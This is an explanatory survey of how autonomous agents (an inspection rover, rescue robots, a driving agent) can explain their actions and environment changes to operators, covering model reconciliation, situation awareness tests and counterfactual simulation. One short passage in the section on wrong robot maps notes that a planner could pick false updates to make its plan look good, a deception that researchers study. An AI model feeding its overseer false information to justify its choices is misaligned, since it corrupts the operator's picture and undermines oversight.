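# Explaining what an autonomous agent did, how its environment changed, and what its operator should do next

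## What an operator needs to know after an agent acts

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without step-by-step instruction. Examples include inspection robots, driverless cars, and programs built on language models that book flights or edit computer code. Most agents work under an operator, a person who supervises the agent and can approve, correct, stop or replace its actions. Operators often see what an agent did before they know why, and sometimes they have to respond before they find out. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people. Most of its work concerns machine-learning models that label or score things. Winikoff (2026) points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that a much smaller part concerns agents.

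Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, give an example small enough to take apart. A wheeled rover patrols a nuclear waste store, where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. It takes a radiation reading at each waypoint on its route, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, its software interprets some sensor data as an obstacle. The rover abandons B and drives to Waypoint C. (This is a worked example for a design on paper, not a report of a trial.)

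An operator who sees the rover turn away has three questions. Why did it do that? What changed? What should I do now?

In the example, the operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B, and the system replies that its sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. This is a decent answer to "why did it do that?", although it explains why the rover skipped B but not why it chose C over, say, going back to A. It answers "what changed?" only if the obstacle exists. It doesn't answer "what should I do now?" Waypoint B still has no radiation reading, and the reply doesn't help the operator choose between sending the rover by another route, waiting, asking a person to clear the aisle, and accepting a gap in the inspection.

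The same questions arise outside nuclear stores. In the debrief for *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, researchers ask participants whether they understood what the anomaly was, what the autonomy did, and what their next steps were when they took over.

### From the sensor to the operator's next command

Six successive stages link the thing in the aisle to the operator's next command: sensing, belief, choice, action, effect and human response. An error can occur at any stage. The rover faults below are hypothetical but of ordinary kinds.

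The agent first senses its environment, and errors can start there. A laser scanner might pick up a false echo from a polished drum or miss a cable on the floor. Software then turns the raw readings into beliefs, which are stored statements that the agent can reason with, such as "there is an obstacle between A and B". Luckcuck and colleagues use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, in which beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its environment, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. These are technical terms and don't imply that the agent has a mental life. The software can form a false belief from an accurate reading, for example by classifying a shadow as an obstacle. A belief can also become outdated, for example when someone wheels away a trolley that the agent still has stored as an obstacle.

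The agent then chooses an action using its policy, the rule for picking an action based on what it observes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a function π that gives an action π(s) for every state s, whereas a plan is one sequence of actions from the current state to the goal. The rover's agent selects among plans that engineers wrote beforehand, while in many other agents the policy is a trained neural network. An agent can choose poorly even when its belief is correct. For example, the obstacle may have been real, but the rover may have had room to drive around it.

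The operator next needs to know what action the agent took and what effect it had, which are easy to confuse. The agent may issue the command "go to C", but the rover stops short because its wheels slip. Or the rover may reach C as commanded but leave the inspection incomplete. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) includes side effects among the things an agent must communicate to its user. Software agents can have serious side effects. An agent that fixes a bug may also remove an unrelated function, and one that runs code may overwrite family photos.

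Last, the operator responds. The system may recommend an action for the operator to take, or it may escalate, which means handing the decision to a human. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means the operator accepts the system's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. More information does not necessarily help with that. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail can overload operators and delay their decisions at a critical moment.

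To find out which stage failed, an investigator needs a trace, which records the agent's observations, actions and results in order. A log of movements alone would show a trip to C, but not whether a false echo or a badly written plan caused it. The rover's architecture therefore routes all information through one component, the Central Executive, where an "Explainer" module stores the sensor data, the corresponding beliefs and the event that triggered each plan.

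### The world, the agent's belief and the operator's belief

The state of the aisle, the agent's belief about it, and the operator's belief about it are separate, and any two can agree while the third differs.

Suppose a rover takes a detour and reports an obstacle in the aisle. If a trolley is blocking the aisle but isn't on the operator's map, the rover is right, even though its detour looks like a malfunction. Bansal and colleagues describe the same effect with a shopping agent that buys a seemingly overpriced part because the cheaper one is incompatible with the user's equipment. If the rover has instead mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, it gives the same report, which is still a true account of why it turned, but an operator who accepts it will also be wrong about the aisle. I think this is the main reason to keep "why did it do that?" separate from "what changed?", because an honest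 explanation of the agent's action can include a false claim about its environment. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching an image of the perceived obstacle so that the operator can check, a small addition that is probably more useful than a longer verbal explanation.

An environment change is a difference between the current world and the one the agent or operator assumed. A trolley that has stood in the same place for a month is still a change if the agent's map was made before it arrived. Drift is a narrower, statistical notion: a change over time in the probability distribution that produces a system's data. Dust that slowly builds up on a scanner and shifts all its readings causes drift, but a single trolley does not.

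How far the operator's understanding falls short, and who is at fault, depends on what information was available. Charles Billings, in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), takes up Richard Pew's distinction between ideal awareness (a perfect match with reality), attainable awareness (what a perfect observer could get from the information supplied) and actual awareness. If the operator overlooked a picture of the aisle that was on the screen, actual awareness fell below attainable, and the remedy is a better display or better training. If no picture reached the screen, paying more attention would not have helped, and the designer has to fix the problem.

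### Kinds of explanation

A rationale is an account of why the agent chose an action. It is faithful if it matches what produced the action, and merely plausible if it sounds right but doesn't match. The rover has a rule about radiation, so "I turned because of high radiation near B" would be a plausible rationale. In this case it would be false, but an operator couldn't tell that from the wording.

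*Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021) contrasts inherently interpretable models, such as decision trees, with methods that analysts apply to an opaque model after training, some of which have access only to its inputs and outputs. Interpretable models can give more faithful explanations, but more complex models have outperformed them, so designers often rely on the methods applied after training.

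People rarely want the whole rationale. They ask contrastive questions, "why this action and not that one?", where the rejected alternative goes by the name of the foil. Winikoff shows what the foil does with an agent that fetches coffee. It can get free, poor coffee from a kitchen with a staff card (its own or a colleague's), better coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in, or good, expensive coffee from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

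- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had its own card;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was out;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When the question is why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, the contrastive explanation needs only two parts of the full one: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff repeated this comparison of full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated decision structures. Once the full explanation exceeded about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same, however long the full one grew.

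Unlike the answer to "Why C and not B?", which explains a choice the rover made, a counterfactual describes what would have happened if one named thing had been different, such as whether the rover would have gone to B without the obstacle. The rover's design also handles a related question about future actions, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer submits the instruction to the agent's reasoning as a dry run and reports which rule blocks it, for example that X is too close to a drum. Luckcuck and colleagues intend this for safety inspectors, but it is also the part of the design closest to answering "What should I do now?", because an operator could use it to check an order before giving it.

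Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, tried to state what an agent needs in order to account for a whole mission and not just one turn. They call the general capacity explainable agency and require four abilities:

- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for choosing among them and what it expected from each.
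- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail, and relate them to its goals and plans.
- It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can propose courses of action that look better in hindsight, or describe what it would have done in other situations.
- It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

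To do this, the agent needs to remember the options it considered as well as the steps it took. The requirement about divergence from the plan covers much of "what changed?", but only the changes the agent noticed. Langley and colleagues also describe a debriefing after a mission with little or no human contact, and none of the four abilities is about what the operator should do next. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, an engineer who has studied operators since the 1980s, argues that explainable AI is mostly retrospective. She says it helps people build a general model of the system, while someone supervising a live task needs displays of the present and the near future.

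### Situation awareness and how to test it

That supervisor needs what Endsley calls situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matches a type of explanation to each level. The table adds the rover as an example.

| Level | What the explanation covers | In the waste store |
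|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The current state of the world | Something seems to lie between A and B; the rover is heading for C |
| 2. Comprehension | The agent's current decision-making | The rule against collisions made it give up B, so B has no reading |
| 3. Projection | Enough to predict the agent's future behaviour | It will finish its round without B unless its plans include a second attempt |

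"What changed?" belongs mainly to level 1 and "why did it do that?" to level 2. No level is dedicated to "what should I do now?" Projection helps answer it, but an operator could forecast the rover's route perfectly and still not know whether the missing reading justifies sending a person in.

Billings cautions against using loss of awareness to explain human error after an accident, because the reasoning tends to be circular. People conclude that the operator erred because they lost awareness, but their evidence for that loss is the error. Avoiding this requires a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on how the task turned out.

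The best-known one is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which she describes in a chapter of the Garland and Endsley volume.

1. Analysts list what the operator needs to know for the task, at all three levels, and write factual questions about it.
2. The operator performs the task in a simulator. At a random moment the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
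3. The operator answers a random selection of the questions from memory, guessing if necessary. Then the simulation resumes.
4. The experimenter scores each answer against the simulator's own data, within a tolerance (10 miles per hour on ground speed, for instance). An expert with full information supplies the correct answer where the computer has none.

The randomness matters because operators who can foresee a freeze prepare for it, and those who know the topic of the questions shift their attention there from elsewhere, which only looks like an improvement. For the rover, the questions might be where it is, whether anything blocks the way to B, which waypoints lack readings, and where it will go after C. The score depends on the true state of the store, so an operator who has adopted the rover's false belief about a shadow rightly gets the related question wrong.

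Freezes might disturb the task. To test this, Endsley had six former military fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. Some missions included a freeze, some had none although the pilots expected one, and in others the pilots expected none. Kills and losses did not differ significantly among the three conditions. Six pilots is a small sample for concluding that freezes have no effect, though earlier studies had suggested the same. The more serious limitation is that the method needs a simulator, or at least a task that someone can safely interrupt.

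Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, in the same volume, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. Their version comes close to directly testing whether an operator knows what changed. Operators answer questions about trends instead of values, such as how the level in the pressuriser has developed compared with the recent past. They choose "increase", "same" or "decrease". The 105 questions cover 35 plant parameters in the past, present and future. The scoring separates missed changes from false alarms, so an operator cannot do well by reporting change everywhere.

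SAGAT is not a universal standard for measuring situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that testers of operational systems still have no single agreed way to measure it, although higher awareness goes with better performance and fewer errors.

### Four things an evaluation can measure

A researcher can evaluate an explanation by testing whether it is faithful, whether the operator understands it, whether the operator can predict the agent, or whether the operator's decision improves.

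Faithfulness concerns the agent and can be tested without an operator. Let s be the state in which the rover turned, and s′ the same state without the belief in an obstacle. If that belief made the difference, then π(s′) ≠ π(s), and in s′ the rover carries on to B. The test can mislead when there are two sufficient reasons. If high radiation would also have turned the rover back, removing the belief doesn't change the action, even though the rover acted on that belief.

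The simplest way to measure whether operators understand what an agent did is to ask them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings only tell researchers about users' opinions. They propose tests with right and wrong answers, many of which measure how well users can predict the agent's behavior. In one, the user sees a state s and an explanation, then picks the action π(s) from a list. In others, the user picks the agent's goal from several candidates or finds a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. Each test has weaknesses. The next action may be easy to guess, and it reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of steps. The explanation also cannot contain the answer to the test, which rules out some useful explanations.

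To test whether an explanation helps with decisions, evaluators measure what the human, or the human and agent together, achieve. Gyevnar and Towers note that people can often complete the task without any explanation. A good score therefore means little unless a comparable group did the same task without an explanation.

Doing well on one of these measures does not guarantee doing well on the others. In the waste store, a complete dump of the rover's trace is faithful, but hardly anyone could follow it in time. The false story about radiation is easy to understand. An operator who has noticed that the rover always turns back at a certain pillar can predict that it will do so again without knowing why. An operator who completely understands the detour may still decide no better if there is no other route to B and nobody is free to clear the aisle. An unfaithful explanation might even improve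 the decision by accident, if it prompts someone to look at the camera.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) provides experimental evidence of such gaps. Users' satisfaction with explanations correlated only weakly with their test performance, and users reported satisfaction even with placebo explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. The users were new to the problem, which involved optimising Social Security, so the finding may not fully apply to experienced operators.

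Winikoff's own experiment is more informative, because the full and contrastive explanations came from the same decision structure and differed mainly in what the contrastive ones left out. It used 104 people's responses to six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Yet those who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who received full ones did. In two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

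Higher trust counts as a success there only because the systems were trustworthy. If a rover had just swerved to avoid a shadow, the same rise in trust would be a failure. Experimenters would have to include cases in which the agent is wrong to detect that failure.

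## A rescue robot whose map differs from its commander's

A rover that correctly detours around a trolley missing from its operator's map looks to the operator as if it has made a mistake. The same problem is common in urban search and rescue. A robot enters a damaged building too dangerous for people, while a commander outside gives it goals and follows its progress on a map. Both start with the same map, drawn before the disaster, but rubble has since blocked some corridors and collapsed walls have left gaps. The robot records these changes as it finds them, but the commander's map doesn't change. To the commander, a sound route can then look like a refusal to use an open corridor or an attempt to drive through a wall.

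The robot could report every change, but the commander is also running the rest of the operation, and the radio link may be poor. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to work out which differences an explanation has to mention. The method, model reconciliation, changes the human's picture of the situation just enough for the robot's plan to make sense.

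### The robot's model and the commander's

A planning model M consists of the available actions (each with the conditions it requires, its effects and its cost), the starting state and the goal. The cost of a plan π in M, cost(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if π reaches the goal, and infinite if it doesn't. Let best(M) be the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M.

The robot uses its own model, M^R, to choose a plan π* for which cost(π*, M^R) = best(M^R). The commander judges π* with a different model, M^H, which represents the commander's beliefs about the robot and the building. The plan looks wrong to the commander when cost(π*, M^H) > best(M^H), either because it seems impossible, in which case its cost is infinite, or because another plan seems to have a lower cost.

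An explanation E is a set of updates to M^H. Each update changes one item, such as a fact about the starting state or a condition that an action requires, to match M^R. Let M′ be the commander's model after the updates. The explanation is complete if cost(π*, M′) = best(M′), which means that the robot's plan is optimal in the commander's updated model. A minimally complete explanation is a complete one with as few updates as possible. It is contrastive in a strong sense, because under M′ the robot's plan must be at least as good as every alternative plan, not just one foil.

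Suppose three routes lead to a trapped person. The commander believes route A is open at a cost of 10, B is blocked, and C is open at a cost of 14. In fact, A is blocked, B is open at a cost of 12, and C is locked. The robot takes B. The models differ on three points, so the robot could send any of 2³ = 8 sets of updates.

| Updates sent | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route for the commander |
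|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | blocked | 14 | A |
| A is blocked | blocked | blocked | 14 | C |
| B is open | 10 | 12 | 14 | A |
| C is locked | 10 | blocked | locked | A |
| A is blocked, B is open | blocked | 12 | 14 | B |
| A is blocked, C is locked | blocked | blocked | locked | none |
| B is open, C is locked | 10 | 12 | locked | A |
| All three | blocked | 12 | locked | B |

If the robot tells its commander only that A is blocked, the commander will expect it to take C, because he or she still thinks B is impossible. If the robot says only that B is open, the commander will know B would work but still consider A better by 2. Given both updates, the commander can see that B, at 12, is better than C, at 14. The robot doesn't have to mention that C is locked, because B would be better even if C were unlocked.

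Because of this omission, the commander still believes that C is open and might send paramedics that way, a risk the definition doesn't account for. A minimal explanation fully explains why the robot acted as it did, but includes only the changes in the environment needed to explain its plan.

Chakraborti and colleagues compare it with two simpler explanations. A model patch lists every difference, here all three updates. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern the plan's actions. Here that is "B is open", which makes the plan look possible but not best.

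### Finding the smallest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through models instead of places on the map:

1. It starts with M^H and no updates.
2. It takes the untested model with the fewest updates, finds the best plan in it, and compares that plan's cost with the cost of π*.
3. If the costs are equal, it stops. The updates made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise it creates further models, each with one more update, and returns to step 2.

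The search tests smaller sets first, so no set smaller than the one it returns can work. It can also save some time by prioritizing updates that concern the robot's plan or the plan the human expects.

The search can be slow because n differences give 2ⁿ possible models, and testing each one means solving a planning problem. On four problems from BlocksWorld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways. With ten differences, it took 48 seconds on the easiest problem and almost two hours on the hardest, which is too slow for a rescue.

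How much the search shortens the explanation depends on the domain. In another BlocksWorld test with ten differences, two or three updates were enough, and a planetary rover domain needed only one or two. A logistics domain with five differences needed four or five, so almost nothing could be left out. Several explanations can also tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value these differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so the number of updates only roughly indicates how helpful a person will find an explanation.

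A minimal explanation can also stop justifying a plan when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. It may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this sees no reason for the tuck. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in the user's model. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

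With a monotonic explanation, the plan is optimal in M′ and stays optimal after any further updates from M^R. For the Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation has two updates, for example that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. To find such an explanation, the search starts from M^R and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. If leaving out one set makes the plan no longer optimal, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In BlocksWorld problems with ten differences, this reduced the number of models searched from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

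In the three-route example, the minimal explanation is already monotonic because it omits only the lock on C, and learning about that lock cannot make B look worse.

### The 2018 human study

This doesn't guarantee that people explain plans this way or find such explanations convincing. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies with a mock search-and-rescue task.

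In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, beside a teammate's outdated map, and marked on the teammate's map whatever would show that the plan was correct and optimal. Everyone did this for 12 plans. Twelve participants had no other instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find short explanations when asked to, but they don't seem to prefer them when nothing limits how much they say. The maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit, which may have encouraged full lists. Participants agreed that map updates were necessary but were less sure that the updates were sufficient. Many added notes, and some compared the plan's cost with the cost of a particular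 alternative.

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. Each saw 12 maps that might be outdated, with a route the robot had planned, and had to decide whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. On six of the maps, the robot always proposed its optimal plan, and the explanation was randomly chosen to be a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. On the others, it sometimes proposed a plan closer to what the participant would expect. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for an explanation. They received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 for a high score.

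Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the correct answer after a model patch or a minimally complete explanation was always "optimal", so someone who accepted every plan would have done well. The plan patches were a better test. On four or five maps (the paper gives both figures), they showed only that the plan would work. Participants mostly judged those correctly too, apparently because they noticed that the explanation hadn't shown the plan to be optimal.

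No group in the study judged the same plans without access to explanations. None of the robots had a wrong map and none of the plans were impossible, although participants were told of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan. Besides judging whether a route is optimal, a commander may have to decide whether to send people in or change the goal.

Under the theory, participants should have needed no explanation when the plan was already optimal on their own map, yet they asked for one about a third of the time. The definition assumes that people can plan as well as the machine, but they can't reliably find the best route through a complicated map, and the penalties gave them a reason to check.

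### Explaining while the robot moves

Even a minimal explanation may be too much to absorb at once. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) split the explanation into parts and deliver each part just before the action that needs it. The strictest of their three methods keeps the whole plan so far consistent with what the human would expect. Another checks only the next action, on the assumption that a busy supervisor doesn't review earlier ones. The third allows for several equally good plans and gives an explanation only when none of them starts the same way as the robot's plan.

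They tested this online with 150 people who supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving spatial puzzles. The introduction to the task left out some facts about the rover, such as its limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera. Participants had to flag questionable actions in a 30-action plan, which included two actions the researchers had inserted at random. Accuracy was 85 to 87% when the explanation came in parts at the right moments, and 80% when a minimally complete explanation came all at once. It fell to 75% when the same explanation came in parts at arbitrary moments, so the timing of the parts mattered more than splitting the explanation up. Participants also reported a lower workload with the well-timed explanations.

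The analysis covered only 94 people, because the researchers excluded anyone who had failed to identify the two inserted actions. It therefore shows that well-timed explanations stop people from questioning sensible actions, but not that they help people catch bad ones.

A robot can also explain by acting. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explanations as actions within the plan, so the planner can weigh them against ordinary actions that reveal the same information. For example, a commander who sees the robot open a door can infer that the door was unlocked. Some participants in the 2018 study likewise left out facts that their teammate could infer from watching the plan succeed. In the three-route example, a commander who has watched the robot drive down B only needs to be told that A is blocked. This doesn't help a commander who has to approve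 the route in advance.

### Explaining a plan or adopting the expected one

Instead of explaining its best plan, the robot can adopt one that the commander already expects. This is an explicable plan: it works in M^R, perhaps at a higher cost, and is optimal or nearly optimal in M^H. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two options by choosing the plan π and explanation E that minimise

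|E| + α × (cost(π, M^R) − best(M^R)),

on condition that π is optimal in the commander's updated model. Here |E| is the number of updates, and α says how many updates the robot should be willing to send to save one unit of cost.

In the human study, the robot's optimal plan cost an average of 5.5 and needed 2.5 updates, a compromise plan cost 8.5 and needed one, and an explicable plan cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of trials, but if they were three options on one map, their scores would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The robot should then explain its optimal plan if α is above 0.5, do what the commander expects if α is below about 0.13, and choose the compromise plan for values in between.

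Sometimes the expected plan is impossible. In a demonstration with a physical Fetch robot, rubble blocked the route the commander expected. For low values of α, the robot cleared a different passage and reported one change to the map. For higher values, it took its optimal route, through a gap left by a collapsed wall, and reported three changes.

Sreedharan and colleagues get similar behaviour by assigning a penalty to each explanation. In their example, an ordinary move has a penalty of 10. When the penalty for an update was 1, the robot took its best route and sent two updates. When it was 100, the robot took a longer route through a door and sent one. Their method turns the task into an ordinary planning problem, for which fast software exists. It solved all 15 problems in a test domain about elevators, where a search through models solved one. In a domain about a robot gripper, it solved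 five and the search solved six.

An explicable plan takes less of the commander's attention but leaves the commander's map uncorrected. If the robot uses 16 units of effort to avoid mentioning a collapsed wall, the commander never learns that the wall collapsed. That might be sensible for one errand over a poor radio link, but it seems unwise over a long operation, because other people will rely on the same map.

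### When the robot misjudges what the commander believes

All these calculations start from M^H, so the robot needs to know what the commander believes. In a rescue, it might assume that the commander still has the original map, but that assumption fails as soon as someone else radios in a report. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would normally have to learn M^H.

One response, described in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), is to give an explanation that works for every model the user might plausibly have. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the commander puts the cost of C at 14 or 11. At 11, C still costs less than B after the two updates, so the robot also has to report that C is locked. This makes the explanation longer, but it then works for either estimate.

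The robot can also learn M^H through dialogue. In Ho and Tran's *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes a plan and some updates to M^H. The human accepts, says which updates are redundant, says why the plan seems impossible, or offers a cheaper plan, and each answer reveals part of M^H. In the three-route example, the commander would first object that B is blocked. On hearing that it is open, the commander would object that A is cheaper. Once the robot reports that A is blocked, they agree. C never comes up, so the robot doesn't discover that the commander is wrong about it. Ho and Tran point out that agreement can hide such differences. Their method also assumes truthful parties, perfect communication and a shared vocabulary, and a program played the human.

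*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the commander asked "Why not C?", the robot would look for a plan that uses C and find that none exists.

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) represent the user's beliefs as probabilities. Their robot first mentions the actions that best distinguish its plan from others the user considers possible. In a warehouse, "I will grab a red circle" is more informative than "I will navigate to the central corridor", which could be part of almost any plan. Mentioning the most informative actions first conveys the robot's goal sooner than listing the steps in order, but the user still doesn't learn what has changed in the building.

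Even a robot that knows M^H exactly may be wrong about M′, because people don't update their beliefs one item at a time. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people everyday statements, a fact that contradicted them and an explanation, then asked which statements they would keep, alter or discard. In the 60-participant experiment that counted individual changes, 67% of the revisions went further than consistency required. Where one change was enough, people made between two and three on average. The study used verbal puzzles rather than maps, but a commander who hears that a collapse has blocked A may similarly decide that the whole wing is unsafe, including B. Monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because it covers only further updates that agree with the robot's model.

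### When the robot's own map is wrong

The definition also assumes that M^R is correct. Suppose A is actually open, and the robot's scanner has mistaken smoke for rubble. The explanation "A is blocked, B is open" is still complete, minimal and monotonic. But as with the rover that mistook a shadow for an obstacle, a faithful explanation passes on the robot's false belief, and here the commander's belief about A was correct until the robot explained itself.

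Chakraborti and colleagues note that if updates did not have to agree with M^R, a planner using the same method could choose false ones that make its plan look good. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) devotes a chapter to such deception.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot and the human correct each other, assuming that neither starts with a complete model. When the human interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict, a language model identifies which facts each is missing. The proposed experiment would measure the human's understanding with SAGAT. It covers only cases where both sides' information is correct but incomplete, which excludes a robot that mistakes smoke for rubble.

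*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles false beliefs, using a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's lists of known objects, objects currently in view, and possible and blocked actions, and reports the mismatch. The system doesn't need a full model of the user because it can infer the relevant expectation from the question. If the robot replies that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the system corrects the robot's model.

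The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded or staged episodes, running each three times. It was right every time about objects missing from the robot's model, 79% of the time about unmet conditions for an action, and 78% of the time when suggesting how to recover. Some errors came from obscure labels, such as a cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a glossary raised accuracy on unmet conditions from 79% to 92%. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that generated them, and there has been no user study yet.

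Letting the human overrule the robot makes sense when the human can see the drawer. A rescue commander with an outdated map could overwrite a correct observation with a false one, so someone has to look again. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) has the robot treat its model as incomplete, form hypotheses about what is missing, and act to test them. A rescue robot working this way could drive close enough to A to tell smoke from rubble before asking the commander to change the map.

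## A driving agent explained by rerunning the scene in a simulator

Unlike the rubble around a rescue robot, other drivers respond to what a car does, and the car responds to them. A list of differences between two maps therefore rarely explains why a driving agent changed lanes. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), a system that looks for the reason by rerunning the scene in a simulator with one thing altered to see whether the car still changes lanes. A language model chooses the alterations and writes up the results. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title.

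### From the question to the explanation

AXIS needs a simulator that can reproduce the scene, including the way each vehicle chooses its actions. The researchers used a two-dimensional driving simulator with 20 time steps per second, in which planning algorithms control the vehicles. An explanation takes six steps:

1. A user asks about one vehicle at one moment, for example "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" at time step 80, four seconds into the scene.
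2. AXIS turns vehicle 0's observations into text. Besides numbers such as positions and speeds, the text contains named manoeuvres, such as "change lane right", which group many small movements of the steering wheel and pedals.
3. The language model picks one query from a fixed list.
4. The simulator goes to the time named in the query, makes the alteration and runs the scene to its end. AXIS turns the result into text, along with vehicle 0's reward, a score with components such as the time taken to reach its goal.
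5. The language model writes a provisional explanation. It then picks another query or replies "DONE".
6. After ten rounds at most, it writes a final explanation based on the whole exchange.

The process took about five rounds on average. The list contains four types of query:

| Query | Example | What the simulator does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | add([2, 68], [−3, 14]) | Places an extra vehicle at the first position, with the second as its goal | The scene with the extra vehicle |
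| remove | remove(1) | Deletes vehicle 1 from the start | The scene without vehicle 1 |
| whatif | whatif(1, [turn], 40) | Makes vehicle 1 turn at time step 40 | The scene after the forced turn |
| what | what(1, 40) | Looks up vehicle 1 at time step 40 and alters nothing | Vehicle 1's state and action at that time |

The design of AXIS draws on the counterfactual effect size model, a psychological theory that people pick out a cause that goes together with the outcome across many slightly different versions of events. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking because a sober driver would have missed the tree, while a drunk one would have crashed even if the tree hadn't been there. In AXIS, the language model tries a few versions of events and interprets the results without calculating an effect size.

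### The lane change

In the paper's main example, a road with two parallel lanes leads to a T-junction. Vehicle 0 is in the right lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in front of it from the left lane and brakes hard to turn right at the junction, where vehicle 2 is waiting for both to pass. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane and drives on.

The user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes left, and the language model makes four queries:

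| Query | Result | The language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | Vehicle 1 was changing to the right lane | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying in lane would have been less safe and less efficient |
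| what(2, 60) | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1's earlier lane change blocked its path and slowed it down.

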